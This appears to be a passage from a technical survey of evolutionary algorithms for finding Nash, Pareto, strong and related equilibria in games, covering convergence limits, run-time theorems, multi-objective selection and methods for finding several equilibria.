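Player 1 shows heads too often, so tails does well for player 2. Once tails is common in player 2's population, it also does well for player 1, who wants to match. By generation 5, player 1 has shifted to tails and heads is recovering in player 2's population. The populations circle the equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by about 12 percent per generation. In the limit of very small steps, which is the model biologists use, p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant and the path is a closed loop. Real generations are finite steps, so the path spirals outward. In a population of 50, one of the two types eventually dies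 out, and only mutation can bring it back.

Evolving mixed strategies directly does not solve the problem. If player 1's best member plays heads with probability 0.6, selection pushes player 2's population towards always showing tails. If player 1's best member plays heads with probability exactly 0.5, every member of player 2's population scores 0, so selection has no effect and the population drifts.

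### General limits

A learning rule is *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments may depend on what everybody is playing but not on the other players' payoffs. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule that depends only on the current strategies can converge to Nash equilibrium in every game. Their counterexamples include games with three players and two strategies each. Coevolution is uncoupled because each population evolves using only its own player's payoffs. Searches that minimise a sum over all the players' possible gains, such as the one by Pavlidis and colleagues, are not uncoupled.

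Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) went further for a large, standard family of no-regret rules in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria: They Do Not Mix*. A no-regret rule guarantees that, averaged over time, a player does almost as well as the best fixed strategy would have done in hindsight. (This regret accumulates over a sequence of games, unlike the regret of a single profile.) They proved that when these rules run in continuous time, with any number of players, an equilibrium can be both stable and attracting only if it is strict, and therefore pure. The family includes the small-step model of selection above, so the circling in matching pennies is typical of mixed equilibria.

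Neither result covers rules that use every player's payoffs. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) dropped the uncoupled condition and considered any continuous rule that maps the current mixed profile to the next one. They proved that for some games, no such rule converges to the Nash equilibria from every starting point. Those games are degenerate, meaning that small changes in the payoffs would destroy the structure the proof relies on. For ε-approximate equilibria with small enough ε, however, the failure extends to a non-negligible set of games.

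All three theorems concern deterministic rules, whereas evolutionary algorithms use random numbers and keep many candidates. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that uncoupled players who randomise and remember two rounds can always reach a pure equilibrium if the game has one. The theorems also don't cover Chen's method, which restarts a descent at random points. But a method the theorems don't cover may still be slow, and a coevolutionary algorithm with large populations behaves much like the smooth deterministic model.

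### Averages, archives and varied opponents

Even if the populations cycle, their average over time may be the equilibrium. In the small-step model of matching pennies, let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play heads. The logarithm of player 1's odds of heads, p/(1 − p), changes at the rate 2(2q − 1). The odds return to their starting value after each full cycle, so 2q − 1 must average zero over the cycle, which means q averages 1/2. The same argument shows that p averages 1/2. More generally, in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies of any two no-regret players approach an equilibrium.

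This guarantee does not carry over to other games. With more players, or payoffs that are not opposed, no-regret play leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium in which the players' choices may be correlated. Averaging each player's strategies separately discards that correlation. Averaging can also give the wrong answer when the rule is too crude. For example, the four firms that alternate between 0 and 101 average 50.5, a quarter more than the equilibrium output.

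Using the average inside the loop works better in that market, with each firm replying to the average of its competitors' past outputs. Starting from 50, the firms choose 26, then 44, 41, 40.6 and 40.5, and settle at 40.4. Each new output changes the average less as the history grows, so the overcorrections shrink. Keeping an archive of past opponents and scoring new strategies against all of them has the same effect in this market, because expected profit depends only on the opponents' average output. However, in 1964 Lloyd Shapley constructed a two-player game, with three strategies per player, in which replying to the average cycles forever.

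Varied opponents also help when the cycle runs through pure strategies. *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* (Benford and Lehre, 2024) gives an example from a small version of Nim. The game starts with six counters, players take turns removing one or two, and whoever cannot move loses. A strategy is a string of six digits, where the i-th digit is the number to take when i counters remain. Then 111121 beats 122112, which beats 121222, which beats 111121, regardless of who moves first. A search that keeps only its latest winner can go around this cycle without finding the best strategy, which is to leave a multiple of three counters whenever possible.

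In earlier work, the same two researchers proved this weakness for a class of symmetric zero-sum games. An algorithm that carries only one individual into each new generation cannot find the optimal strategies efficiently, whereas one that draws many varied opponents finds them in polynomial time with high probability. Algorithms for very large games build on the same idea by keeping a growing population of complete policies.

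### Proven running times

A run-time theorem bounds the number of payoff evaluations an algorithm needs to find a solution. Per Kristian Lehre and co-authors have proved most of the known run-time theorems for competing populations. In the table, n is the length of each strategy in bits, except in the last three rows, where it is the number of positions in the game. C and c are constants, and λ is the population size.

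| Game | What the algorithm keeps | Proven time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BILINEAR, equilibrium near a corner | Two populations | Polynomial on average, for an approximate solution | *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation* |
| BILINEAR, equilibrium near the centre | One pair of strategies | Order n^1.5 on average | *Concentration Tail-Bound Analysis of Coevolutionary and Bandit Learning Algorithms* |
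| DIAGONAL | One strategy per player, λ offspring | At most 24(2 − δ)λn on average, for a solution within δ | Lehre and Lin |
| Nim, taking up to k counters | One set of move probabilities | C(kn)⁵ log² n, with high probability | Benford and Lehre |
| Silver Dollar, k coins | The same | Cn^(5 + 3k + 2/k) log² n, with high probability | Benford and Lehre |
| Chomp, Turning Turtles | The same | n^(c log n), with high probability | Benford and Lehre |

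BILINEAR has the same structure as matching pennies. Each player chooses a string of n bits, and the payoffs depend only on the numbers of ones, X and Y. Apart from a constant, player 1's payoff is (X − βn)(Y − αn), where α and β are fixed fractions, and player 2's is the negative of that. The equilibrium is at X = βn and Y = αn. For each child, Lehre's algorithm draws two random pairs from the two populations, keeps the dominant pair and flips each bit with probability χ/n. The proof follows the populations through part of their cycle. At first both lose ones, and once enough of player 1's strategies have fallen below βn, player 2's strategies start to regain ones.

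The proof requires α to exceed 0.8 by a margin and β to be close to zero. It doesn't cover exact solutions, although in Lehre's experiments the algorithm found the exact equilibrium for any α and β. Lehre also proved that above a certain mutation rate the algorithm takes exponential time on any problem. A rough calculation shows why. The algorithm draws each strategy about twice per generation, so even one that wins every comparison leaves only about two copies. Each copy escapes mutation with probability about e^(−χ). If χ is above ln 2, or about 0.69, fewer than one intact copy survives on average, so the population loses its best strategies.

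The search that keeps a single pair finds the equilibrium but then moves away from it. When α and β are close to 1/2, it needs on the order of n^1.5 steps to reach the equilibrium. From any starting point, including the equilibrium, it takes only on the order of n steps to move a distance proportional to √n away. For n = 1,000, these are about 32,000 and 1,000 steps, ignoring constant factors. Anyone using such an algorithm has to recognise and store the equilibrium during the short time the search spends there.

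The DIAGONAL game is the clearest case for giving each player a separate population. Player 1 wins if their string has at least as many ones as player 2's. A single population of pairs, scored by player 1's payoff, gets almost no guidance, because about half of all pairs score 1 and the rest score 0. Lehre and Lin proved that this approach takes exponential time with overwhelming probability. Scoring pairs by regret would not help. Unless player 1's string is all ones, the losing player could switch strings and win, so the larger of the two players' regrets is 1.

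With coevolution, player 2 adds a few ones to get ahead, player 1 has to catch up, and the contest moves both strings towards all ones. This works only while the players stay close together. If one gets too far ahead, all the other's offspring lose and the players disengage. To rule this out, the theorem requires about 6 × 10³⁶ offspring per generation for n = 100, a mutation rate of 0.5 and δ = 0.5. In the experiments, 1,000 offspring were enough for n = 1,000, with the best results at a mutation rate of 0.6.

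The bounds for Nim and the other board games are also far from practical. The algorithm stores a probability for every move in every position, draws two strategies from these probabilities, plays them against each other and raises the probabilities of the winner's moves. Both players draw from the same probabilities, so the algorithm has one population rather than two. For Nim with 101 positions and k = 2, the factor (kn)⁵ alone is about 3 × 10¹¹, while working backwards from the end of the game takes a few hundred steps. Benford and Lehre aim to understand when coevolution works at all, and say they are not offering a better way to solve these games.

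In *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, Lin (2025) proves a different kind of bound, on the total shortfall from the equilibrium payoff over T rounds. The payoffs are unknown and noisy, and the players learn them by playing. The algorithm randomly perturbs its estimated payoffs, solves the resulting game by linear programming and keeps the new strategy if it scores better. With ten strategies each, payoffs between 0 and 1 and the smallest constant the theorem allows, the bound is an average of 0.46 per round after a million rounds and 0.05 after a hundred million.

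All of these theorems concern two players with opposed payoffs. Lehre notes that the general framework extends to more than two populations, but the proofs do not. The nearest result for more players is Thomas Jansen and Paul Wiegand's 2004 analysis of *cooperative* coevolution, which divides one bit string into k blocks and mutates them in turn. Treating each block as a player, with the same payoff for all, gives a k-player game that is not zero-sum. But the analysis measures the time to reach the best joint outcome, and an equilibrium of such a game can be much worse than the best outcome. There is no comparable guarantee for mixed equilibria in general games with three or more players, which are the main concern of this literature.

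## Searching for Pareto equilibria and equilibria that resist groups

In the cooperative game that Jansen and Wiegand analysed, all players share one payoff, so it is clear which joint outcome is best. When payoffs differ, one player's best outcome may be another's worst, and the nearest equivalent to a best joint outcome is the set of Pareto equilibria. An algorithm can search for them by treating the game as an optimisation problem with one objective per player, the kind of problem NSGA-II was built for.

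### One objective per player

A profile P *Pareto-dominates* Q if every player gets at least as much at P as at Q and at least one gets more. NSGA-II ranks profiles by this relation using only their payoffs, so the ranking does not reflect what a player could gain by changing strategy alone.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the consequence. In one version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If player 1 defects with probability x and player 2 with probability y, player 1 expects 3 + 2x − 3y − xy, and player 2 expects the same with x and y swapped. When both probabilities are above zero, lowering both by a small amount d gains each player about (1 + x + y)d, so the original profile was dominated. The Pareto equilibria are exactly the profiles in which at least one player always cooperates. Always cooperating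 is never a best reply, so none of these profiles is a Nash equilibrium, and a Pareto search moves away from mutual defection, the game's only Nash equilibrium.

In the three-player game with nine equilibria, the profile (s11, s21, s31) is both a Pareto equilibrium and an equilibrium that resists groups, and it dominates every other pure profile. A Pareto search should find it and discard the other eight equilibria.

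### Why Pareto selection fades as players are added

Suppose the players' payoffs are independent and ties never occur. Given two random profiles P and Q, each player prefers P with probability 1/2. P dominates Q only if all n players prefer P, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and Q dominates P with the same probability. One of the two therefore dominates the other with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is 50 percent for two players, about 6 percent for five and about 0.2 percent for ten.

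NSGA-II with a population of 100 sorts a pool of 200 parents and children and keeps half. Among 200 random profiles with independent payoffs, about 6 are undominated with two players, about 67 with five, and more than 160 with ten. With ten players, the undominated profiles therefore exceed the 100 places in the next generation, and which of them survive depends entirely on the tie-breaker.

Payoffs in real games are rarely independent. In *Nondomination in Large Games*, Mihoc, Lung and colleagues (2011) drew 50 random profiles of a market in which firms choose quantities between 0 and 10. They counted the pairs in which one profile dominated the other and averaged the counts over 30 runs.

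| Firms | Pairs with Pareto dominance, out of 1,225 | Share | Share if payoffs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 628 | 51% | 50% |
| 5 | 617 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 59 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0.0002% |
| 30 | 0 | 0% | practically 0 |

All the firms in this market face the same price, so their profits rise and fall together, which probably explains why dominance is still common with five firms. With more firms, total output varies less from one random profile to the next, relative to its size. Each firm's profit then depends mostly on its own quantity, which is independent of the other firms' quantities. Opposed payoffs make dominance rarer, and in a two-player zero-sum game no profile ever dominates another.

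### Reference points, decomposition and indicators

NSGA-II breaks ties by *crowding distance*. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the front and measures the gap between a candidate's two neighbours, then adds up the gaps over all objectives. With two objectives, sorting undominated candidates by the first also sorts them by the second in reverse, so neighbours in the list are close together. Opris (2025), in *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III*, explains that this no longer holds with three or more objectives, where a candidate can have a crowding distance of zero without being close to any other. NSGA-II takes at least exponential time on one standard benchmark with four or more objectives, according to *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024).

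*A Non-Dominated Sorting Evolutionary Algorithm Updating When Required* (2025) groups the alternatives into three families: dominance-based, decomposition-based and indicator-based.

NSGA-III still uses dominance but replaces the crowding distance with *reference points*, spread evenly over the possible trade-offs between objectives. It assigns each candidate to the nearest line from the origin through a reference point, then fills the remaining places in the next generation with candidates from the points that have the fewest selected so far. With 12 steps per objective, the setting in *Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization of Large-Diameter Si Floating-Zone Crystal Growth* (2025), the number of points grows from 91 for three objectives to 1,820 for five and 293,930 for ten. Games with many players therefore need a coarser grid. In the experiments of *The First Theoretical Approximation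 Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III* (2025), the approximation got worse as the number of reference points grew beyond the population size.

The algorithm MOEA/D uses *decomposition*, which splits the problem into many single-objective problems, for example different weighted sums of the players' payoffs. Each member of the population is a candidate solution to one of them, so selection no longer depends on dominance. The results depend on how well the weights suit the shape of the Pareto front (the payoffs of all Pareto equilibria), as *A many-objective evolutionary algorithm using indicator-driven weight vector optimization* (2025) points out. *Indicators* score the population as a whole, usually by its hypervolume, the volume of payoff space that it dominates. The algorithm SMS-EMOA discards the member whose removal reduces the hypervolume least.

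These methods can restore selection, but they cannot shrink the Pareto front. The OneMinMax benchmark divides a string of n bits into m/2 equal blocks, and its m objectives count the ones and the zeros in each block. Every string is Pareto-optimal, and the front has (2n/m + 1)^(m/2) points. For 40 bits, that is 41 points with two objectives, 441 with four and 59,049 with ten. Opris shows that, for a fixed number of objectives and a population between 1 and about √(log n) times the size of the front, NSGA-III's expected number of generations is at most on the order of n log n times the front size divided by the population size. Within that range, a larger population lowers the bound on generations, but the bound on total evaluations still grows with the front.

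*On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization* (Opris, 2026) extends such bounds to any number of objectives on a harder benchmark, where the search must jump over a gap of k bits. The theorem assumes a population of at least 2(2n/m + 1)^(m/2) for n bits and m objectives, which is about 118,000 for 40 bits and ten objectives. Crossover gives an exponential speed-up in some settings, mainly those with wide gaps.

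NSGA-II is old but sometimes still a good choice. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) showed that a changed crowding distance lets it find the whole front of a four-objective OneMinMax problem efficiently. *Optimal Distribution of Solutions for Crowding Distance on Linear Pareto Fronts* (2025) cites studies in which the unmodified version often beat newer algorithms on real-world problems but clearly lost on artificial ones. The crystal-growth paper cites a similar finding that NSGA-II has outperformed NSGA-III on correlated objectives, which matters for games like the five-firm market, where payoffs move together. But in one setting of the travelling-salesman tests in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), MOEA/D reached a hypervolume of about 80,500 with 100,000 evaluations,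 against 69,200 for SMS-EMOA and 60,900 for NSGA-II. Those tests increased the number of cities, not the number of objectives, so they are weak evidence about adding players.

### Strong Nash equilibria

A strong Nash equilibrium must resist joint deviations by every possible group of players, including single players. There are 2ⁿ − 1 such groups among n players, so ten players can form 1,023 groups and fifteen can form 32,767.

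Gaskó and colleagues describe the concept as combining Nash stability with Pareto efficiency, and repeat a claim that every Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium is strong. The claim holds for two players, whose only groups are the two individuals and the pair, but it can fail for three. Suppose three players each choose *left* or *right*. If all choose left, their payoffs are 1, 1 and 10. If only players 1 and 2 choose right, they get 2 each and player 3 gets 0. Every other combination gives everyone 0. All left is a Nash equilibrium and Pareto efficient, but players 1 and 2 would both gain by switching to right together.

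Their algorithm, *A-CrDE*, is a differential evolution with *crowding*, which means that each child competes with the most similar member of the population instead of its own parent, and replaces that member if it wins. To compare two strategy profiles P and Q, the algorithm goes through every group of players, lets its members switch from P to their strategies in Q while the others stay, and counts the members who gain. It sums the counts over all groups, does the same from Q to P, and selects the profile with the lower total. A faster version samples a fixed share of the groups, between 10 and 40 percent.

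The main test was a *minimum-effort game*. Each player chooses an effort between 0 and 10 and receives the lowest effort in the group minus half of their own. Any profile where all players choose the same effort is a Nash equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, but only the one where everybody chooses 10 is strong. The table gives the average distance from that profile over ten runs, with a population of 50 and up to two billion payoff evaluations. The times are the average times taken to find the profile exactly.

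| Players | Distance, all groups | Time, all groups | Distance, 10% of groups | Time, 10% of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.06 s | – | – |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 s | 0 | 0.06 s |
| 10 | 0 | 5.8 s | 0 | 0.7 s |
| 15 | 5.34 | 329 s | 2.76 | 85 s |

With fifteen players, the results varied widely between runs, and sampling more groups did not help. When 30 percent of groups were sampled, the average distance was 8.84. In its conclusion, the paper also claims success with up to 150 players, but it gives no data to support this. A full comparison with 150 players would involve about 10⁴⁵ groups.

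This game is also easier than it looks. Everybody choosing 10 gives each player 5, the most anyone can get in the game, so simply maximising the total payoff would find it. A harder test would have a strong equilibrium in which some players do worse than they might elsewhere. The second test game comes closer. It has two players with strategies between −1 and 1 and payoffs

u₁ = 3s₁² − s₂² + 4s₂ and u₂ = −s₁² + s₁ − 2s₂.

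A-CrDE found the strong equilibrium (1, −1) in every run. The game also has a Nash equilibrium at (−1, −1), since player 1's payoff depends only on the square of s₁, though Gaskó and colleagues call (1, −1) the only one. The algorithm therefore had to select between two equilibria.

A more serious problem is that the comparison rule counts members who gain even if others in the same group lose. Suppose the left-right game gives each player 1 if all three choose left, gives them 2, 2 and 0 if all choose right, and gives everyone 0 otherwise. All left and all right are both strong equilibria, because no group can make all its members better off by switching. But two players gain when all three switch from left to right, and only one gains when they switch back. All right therefore beats all left, and the search can discard a strong equilibrium.

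The rule can also accept a profile that is not a strong equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has no strong equilibrium, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation benefits both players, for a count of 2. Starting from mutual cooperation, each player gains by defecting alone, also for a count of 2. The two profiles tie, and no other profile beats mutual defection, so the search would return it. Gaskó and colleagues assume that the game has a strong equilibrium, which excludes this case from their proof, but a user usually doesn't know in advance whether one exists.

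If the search finds no strong equilibrium, the game may have none or the search may have missed it. Any candidate it does return must be checked separately against every group of players. Checking a sample of groups is not enough, because if only one group could profitably deviate, a random 10 percent sample would miss it nine times in ten.

### Pareto-optimal Nash and joint Nash–Pareto equilibria

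A *Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium* is a less demanding target. *Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium detection using an evolutionary approach* (Gaskó, Suciu and colleagues, 2012) defines it in two ways. The introduction describes it as a Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium dominates, while the formal definition requires that no profile of the game dominates it. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets the first condition but not the second.

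To compare profile P with profile Q, their rule counts the players who get more at Q than at P and adds the number who would gain by switching alone from P to their strategy in Q. It does the same for Q against P, and the profile with the lower total wins. If one Nash equilibrium gives every player more than another, it correctly wins. But when two equilibria favour different players, the first count works as a majority vote. In the modified left-right game, all right again beats all left, by 1 to 2, although neither dominates the other. Gaskó and colleagues call the rule a "candidate" generative relation and do not prove that its unbeaten profiles are the right ones.

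They tested it with 100 profiles and 1,000 generations on a two-player game and on a minimum-effort game with two to five players, in which efforts run from 0 to 5. They report that the search found the right equilibrium each time. In the minimum-effort game, this is everybody choosing 5, which is again the best profile for every player.

*Joint Nash–Pareto equilibria* combine Nash and Pareto equilibrium in one game. Dumitrescu and colleagues label each player as Nash or Pareto. Strategy profile P beats profile Q if every Pareto player gets strictly more at P and fewer Nash players would gain by switching alone from their strategy in P to their strategy in Q than by switching from Q to P. A profile is therefore unbeaten if no Nash player can gain by moving alone, because no other profile can have fewer players who would gain by switching. It is also unbeaten if a Pareto player already gets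 their highest possible payoff, because no other profile can give that player more.

In their three-firm market, each firm earns 14.06 at the Nash equilibrium. With two Nash firms and one Pareto firm, the Nash firms averaged profits of 10.99 and 11.01 in the final populations and the Pareto firm averaged 29.80, but individual outcomes varied widely. At one extreme, the Pareto firm produces nothing and the other two earn 25 each, as in a two-firm market. At the other, it earns 56.24, practically a monopolist's profit, and the other two earn nothing. With one Nash firm and two Pareto firms, the averages were 17.74, 18.52 and 18.44, and the result resembled the ordinary Pareto front. Labeling firms as Nash or Pareto therefore narrows the set of outcomes much less than one might expect, and a user would still have to choose among very different profiles.

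### Group deviations that would unravel

In the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors could agree to cooperate, but each would then want to break the agreement. *Coalition-proof* equilibria, which Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston introduced in 1987, don't have to resist such agreements. They only have to resist a group's deviation if no smaller group within it would want to deviate further, and the same test applies to the smaller group's deviation. Mutual defection is therefore coalition-proof, though it is not a strong equilibrium.

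Gaskó, Dumitrescu and Lung (2011), in *Modified Strong and Coalition Proof Nash Equilibria*, used a three-player game that shows the difference. Players 1 and 2 choose A, B or C, and player 3 chooses A or B. The game has two pure Nash equilibria:

- (C, C, A), which pays 0, 0 and 10
- (A, A, B), which pays −1, −1 and 5

At (C, C, A), players 1 and 2 could both move to B and earn 1 each. But either could then earn 2 by going back to C alone, so the agreement would not hold and (C, C, A) is coalition-proof. (A, A, B) is not coalition-proof, because all three players prefer (C, C, A). The *modified strong* equilibrium, a related concept with a different definition of credible groups, selects (A, A, B) instead.

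The search found both equilibria using 300 profiles, 150 generations and ten runs. It also succeeded on two continuous games, one with two players and one with three.

The comparison rule for coalition-proofness is nevertheless doubtful. It counts the members of groups who gain by deviating, then adds the members of smaller groups who would then gain by deviating further. Further deviations should make the first one less of a threat, but the rule counts them against the original profile. In the prisoner's dilemma, if only strict gains count, mutual cooperation scores 2 and mutual defection scores 4. A lower score is better, so mutual cooperation ranks higher, although mutual defection is the coalition-proof equilibrium. As with the Pareto-optimal rule, the paper calls this rule a candidate and offers no proof.

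### Berge–Zhukovskii equilibria

A *Berge–Zhukovskii equilibrium* reverses the Nash condition. If any one player keeps their strategy, the others cannot raise that player's payoff by changing theirs, even together. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is mutual cooperation, since a cooperator does best when the other player also cooperates.

The rule follows the pattern of Nash ascendancy. To compare profiles P and Q, it counts the players who would be better off staying at P while everyone else moved to Q, does the same with P and Q swapped, and the profile with the lower count wins. In the market of Mihoc and colleagues, the rule ranked one profile above the other in 55 percent of random pairs with two firms, 71 percent with five, 82 percent with ten and nearly all with thirty. Under Pareto dominance, the share falls as firms are added.

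Mihoc and colleagues conclude that a relation that almost never ties two profiles is as unhelpful as one that almost always does. That seems too harsh for this market. Any firm that produces something does best when its competitors produce nothing, so the rule nearly always prefers the profile with the lower total output. Its comparisons are consistent and lead towards an equilibrium. However, the equilibria are odd, because they are the profiles in which at most one firm produces anything.

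Lung, Suciu and colleagues (2015), in *Characterization and Detection of ϵ-Berge-Zhukovskii Equilibria*, added a tolerance ε to the rule and used it in NSGA-II, with 150 profiles and 150 generations. Their printed formula adds ε where the definition requires subtracting it, but the results fit the definition. In their test game, each player chooses how many of 10 units to contribute to a common pot, and every player receives 0.4 times the total. The Berge-Zhukovskii equilibrium is for everyone to contribute everything. The search approximated the set of ε-equilibria well for two and three players.

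With three players, each gets 12 if everyone contributes fully and 10 if nobody contributes. With two players, full contribution gives each only 8. The Berge–Zhukovskii equilibrium describes mutual support, but in the two-player game it leaves both players worse off than the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody contributes.

Lung and colleagues' second test treats the nodes of a network as players, each choosing a community to belong to. NSGA-II struggles with more than five or six objectives, so they used a different algorithm that keeps pairs of profiles and changes the strategies of the players with the lowest payoffs. On artificial networks of 128 nodes with 16 links each, it recovered the known communities in almost all runs when up to 7 of each node's links led outside its community. It did significantly better than three established methods on several of the hardest networks. The test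 measured only how well the search recovered communities, and it remains unproven whether this game has a Berge–Zhukovskii equilibrium.

### Multilateral equilibria

Blagojević and Schütte (2026), in *Existence of Multilateral Nash Equilibria for Families of Games*, defined a *k-lateral* equilibrium as one at which no group of k players can raise any member's payoff by changing strategies together. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is 1-lateral, and every k-lateral equilibrium is also (k − 1)-lateral.

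The condition is stricter than strong Nash stability against groups of the same size, because one member's gain is enough to break it, even if the others lose. For example, consider an election in which the five voters are also the candidates and each cares only about winning. If everyone votes for candidate 1, no two voters can change the result, so the profile is 2-lateral. Three voters can elect one of themselves, so it is not 3-lateral. It is still a strong Nash equilibrium, because the other two in the group gain nothing.

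For k = n, every player must have their highest payoff in the whole game. The profile s11, s21, s31 in the three-player game meets this condition, but few games have such a profile. Markets with competing firms usually fail at k = 2. In Blagojević and Schütte's example, two firms earn 3,200 and 900 at the Nash equilibrium, and the first firm could earn 4,512.50 if the second stopped producing.

Their paper proves existence theorems and proposes no search algorithm, but it defines a score that a search could use. The score of a profile is the largest gain that any member of a group of k players could get if the group changed strategies together. It is zero exactly at the k-lateral equilibria, and for k = 1 it is the largest regret. In a finite game, only pure joint changes need checking, because a group never has to randomise to get the best outcome for a single member. With ten players and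 ten strategies each, that means checking 4,500 combinations for k = 2 (45 pairs with 100 joint choices each) and 120,000 for k = 3. This shortcut doesn't work for strong equilibria, because a mixture can benefit every member of a group even if no pure change does.

This score may have a minimum above zero, unlike the largest regret, because some games have no k-lateral equilibrium for k above 1. A run that ends above zero may therefore have failed, or it may have found the most stable profile in the game.

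## Finding several equilibria of one game

Every equilibrium has a score v of zero, so a search stops at the first one it reaches, which may not be the one the user needs. In *On the Computation of All Global Minimizers Through Particle Swarm Optimization*, Parsopoulos and Vrahatis (2004) argue that reliably predicting a game's outcome requires finding all its equilibria, because their outcomes can be very different.

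Researchers have tried restarting the search, changing the score after each success (*deflection*), and keeping one population spread over several equilibria (*crowding* or *niching*).

### Restarts

After each run, the search starts again from a new random population, and nothing prevents it from returning to the same equilibrium. Suppose a game has n equilibria, each equally likely to be hit, and all k runs succeed. Each equilibrium escapes all the runs with probability (1 − 1/n)ᵏ, so the expected number found is

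n[1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ].

If each run is equally likely to find any of 13 equilibria, 18 runs find about 9.9 different ones on average. Finding all 13 takes an average of 13(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/13), or about 41 runs. The last equilibrium takes 13 of these on average, because each run has a 1 in 13 chance of finding it.

### Deflection

Deflection raises the score around every equilibrium already found, so that selection favours other parts of the game. If the search has found s₁ to sₘ, it continues with

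F(s) = v(s) / [T₁(s) × … × Tₘ(s)], where Tᵢ(s) = tanh(λ‖s − sᵢ‖).

Here ‖s − sᵢ‖ is the distance between two profiles, written as lists of probabilities, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. With λ = 1, a profile at distance 0.1 from a known equilibrium scores ten times as high as before, and one at distance 2 scores only 4 percent higher. Equilibria not yet found still score zero. A larger λ confines the effect to a smaller neighbourhood around each known equilibrium.

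*Deflection and Stretching Techniques for Detection of Multiple Minimizers in Multimodal Optimization* (Parsopoulos and Vrahatis, 2021) dates the technique to 1997, when Magoulas, Vrahatis and Androulakis used it in training neural networks.

### The 2005 experiments

Pavlidis and colleagues compared restarts against deflection on six games, using nine algorithms and repeating each setting 30 times. They found all the equilibria of each game with Gambit's polynomial solver, then allowed 8 to 20 runs depending on the number of equilibria, which a real user would not know in advance.

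Each cell in the table gives the average number of different equilibria found with restarts, followed by the average with deflection. The descriptions of differential evolution (DE) give the member the mutation starts from and the number of differences it adds.

| | 4 players, 2 strategies | 4 players, 2 strategies (second game) | 5 players, 2 strategies | 3 players, 2 strategies | 3 players, 3 strategies | 2 players, 4 strategies |
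|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibria | 3 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Runs allowed | 8 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Expected from restarts if all were equally likely | 2.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| CMA-ES | 2.6, 3.0 | 3.3, 4.3 | 2.4, 3.0 | 2.7, 7.4 | 1.8, 10.3 | 5.9, 13.9 |
| DE, best member, one difference | 2.4, 3.0 | 3.4, 4.7 | 2.4, 3.1 | 2.7, 6.7 | 1.3, 10.4 | 6.3, 13.9 |
| DE, random member, one difference | 2.7, 2.9 | 2.7, 4.3 | 1.7, 1.2 | 2.8, 7.2 | 1.7, 10.6 | 6.4, 13.8 |
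| DE, target moved towards the best, one difference | 2.4, 3.0 | 2.8, 4.6 | 2.4, 3.2 | 2.5, 7.3 | 1.3, 10.5 | 5.5, 14.0 |
| DE, best member, two differences | 2.8, 3.0 | 3.3, 4.3 | 2.8, 3.0 | 3.0, 7.9 | 1.9, 9.1 | 7.0, 13.7 |
| DE, random member, two differences | 2.6, 3.0 | 1.0, 0.9 | 1.5, 1.6 | 2.7, 6.8 | 0.3, 0.7 | 6.9, 11.9 |
| DE, trigonometric mutation | 2.7, 3.0 | 2.9, 4.5 | 2.5, 2.6 | 2.8, 7.6 | 1.5, 10.2 | 6.3, 13.6 |
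| Swarm, fixed multiplier | 2.7, 3.0 | 3.4, 4.7 | 2.5, 3.0 | 2.9, 7.0 | 1.4, 10.5 | 5.3, 14.2 |
| Swarm, falling weight | 2.5, 3.0 | 3.2, 4.9 | 2.3, 3.4 | 2.1, 6.9 | 1.2, 10.5 | 4.6, 14.3 |

Deflection found more equilibria in all but two of the 54 comparisons, and the gain was largest in the games with the most equilibria. In the game with 13 equilibria, the best algorithm found 10.6 on average, although 18 runs would have been enough to find them all without repeats. The best algorithm found the smallest share of equilibria in the five-player game, averaging 3.4 out of 5.

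Deflection also takes more evaluations when few equilibria remain to be found. In the first game, CMA-ES needed 8,830 evaluations per equilibrium with deflection and 3,345 with restarts. In the game with 13 equilibria, it needed 2,304 with deflection and 7,753 with restarts, because restarts mostly found the same equilibria again.

### Why restarts found so few

Restarts can fall short of the expected 9.9 either because runs fail or because most of them end at the same few equilibria. Readers can tell which from the evaluation counts.

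In the game with 13 equilibria, CMA-ES evaluates 10 candidates per generation for up to 1,000 generations, so a failed run uses 10,000 evaluations. In at least one of the 30 repetitions, CMA-ES found only one equilibrium in 18 runs, using at most 11,882 evaluations in total. One failure would have left about 110 evaluations for each of the other 17 runs, far too few to converge. All 18 runs therefore almost certainly succeeded and reached the same equilibrium, which would have given a user good reason to think it was the only one.

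The *basins* of the equilibria, the regions that lead to each one, must differ greatly in size. If one equilibrium attracted most runs and the other twelve were equally likely, an average of 1.8 distinct equilibria from 18 successful runs would mean that it drew about 96 percent of runs and each of the others about 0.4 percent. Finding all 13 would then take about 840 runs, not 41.

Failed runs explain some of the other results. The version of differential evolution that adds two differences to a random member averaged 0.3 equilibria per run in this game, so most runs found none.

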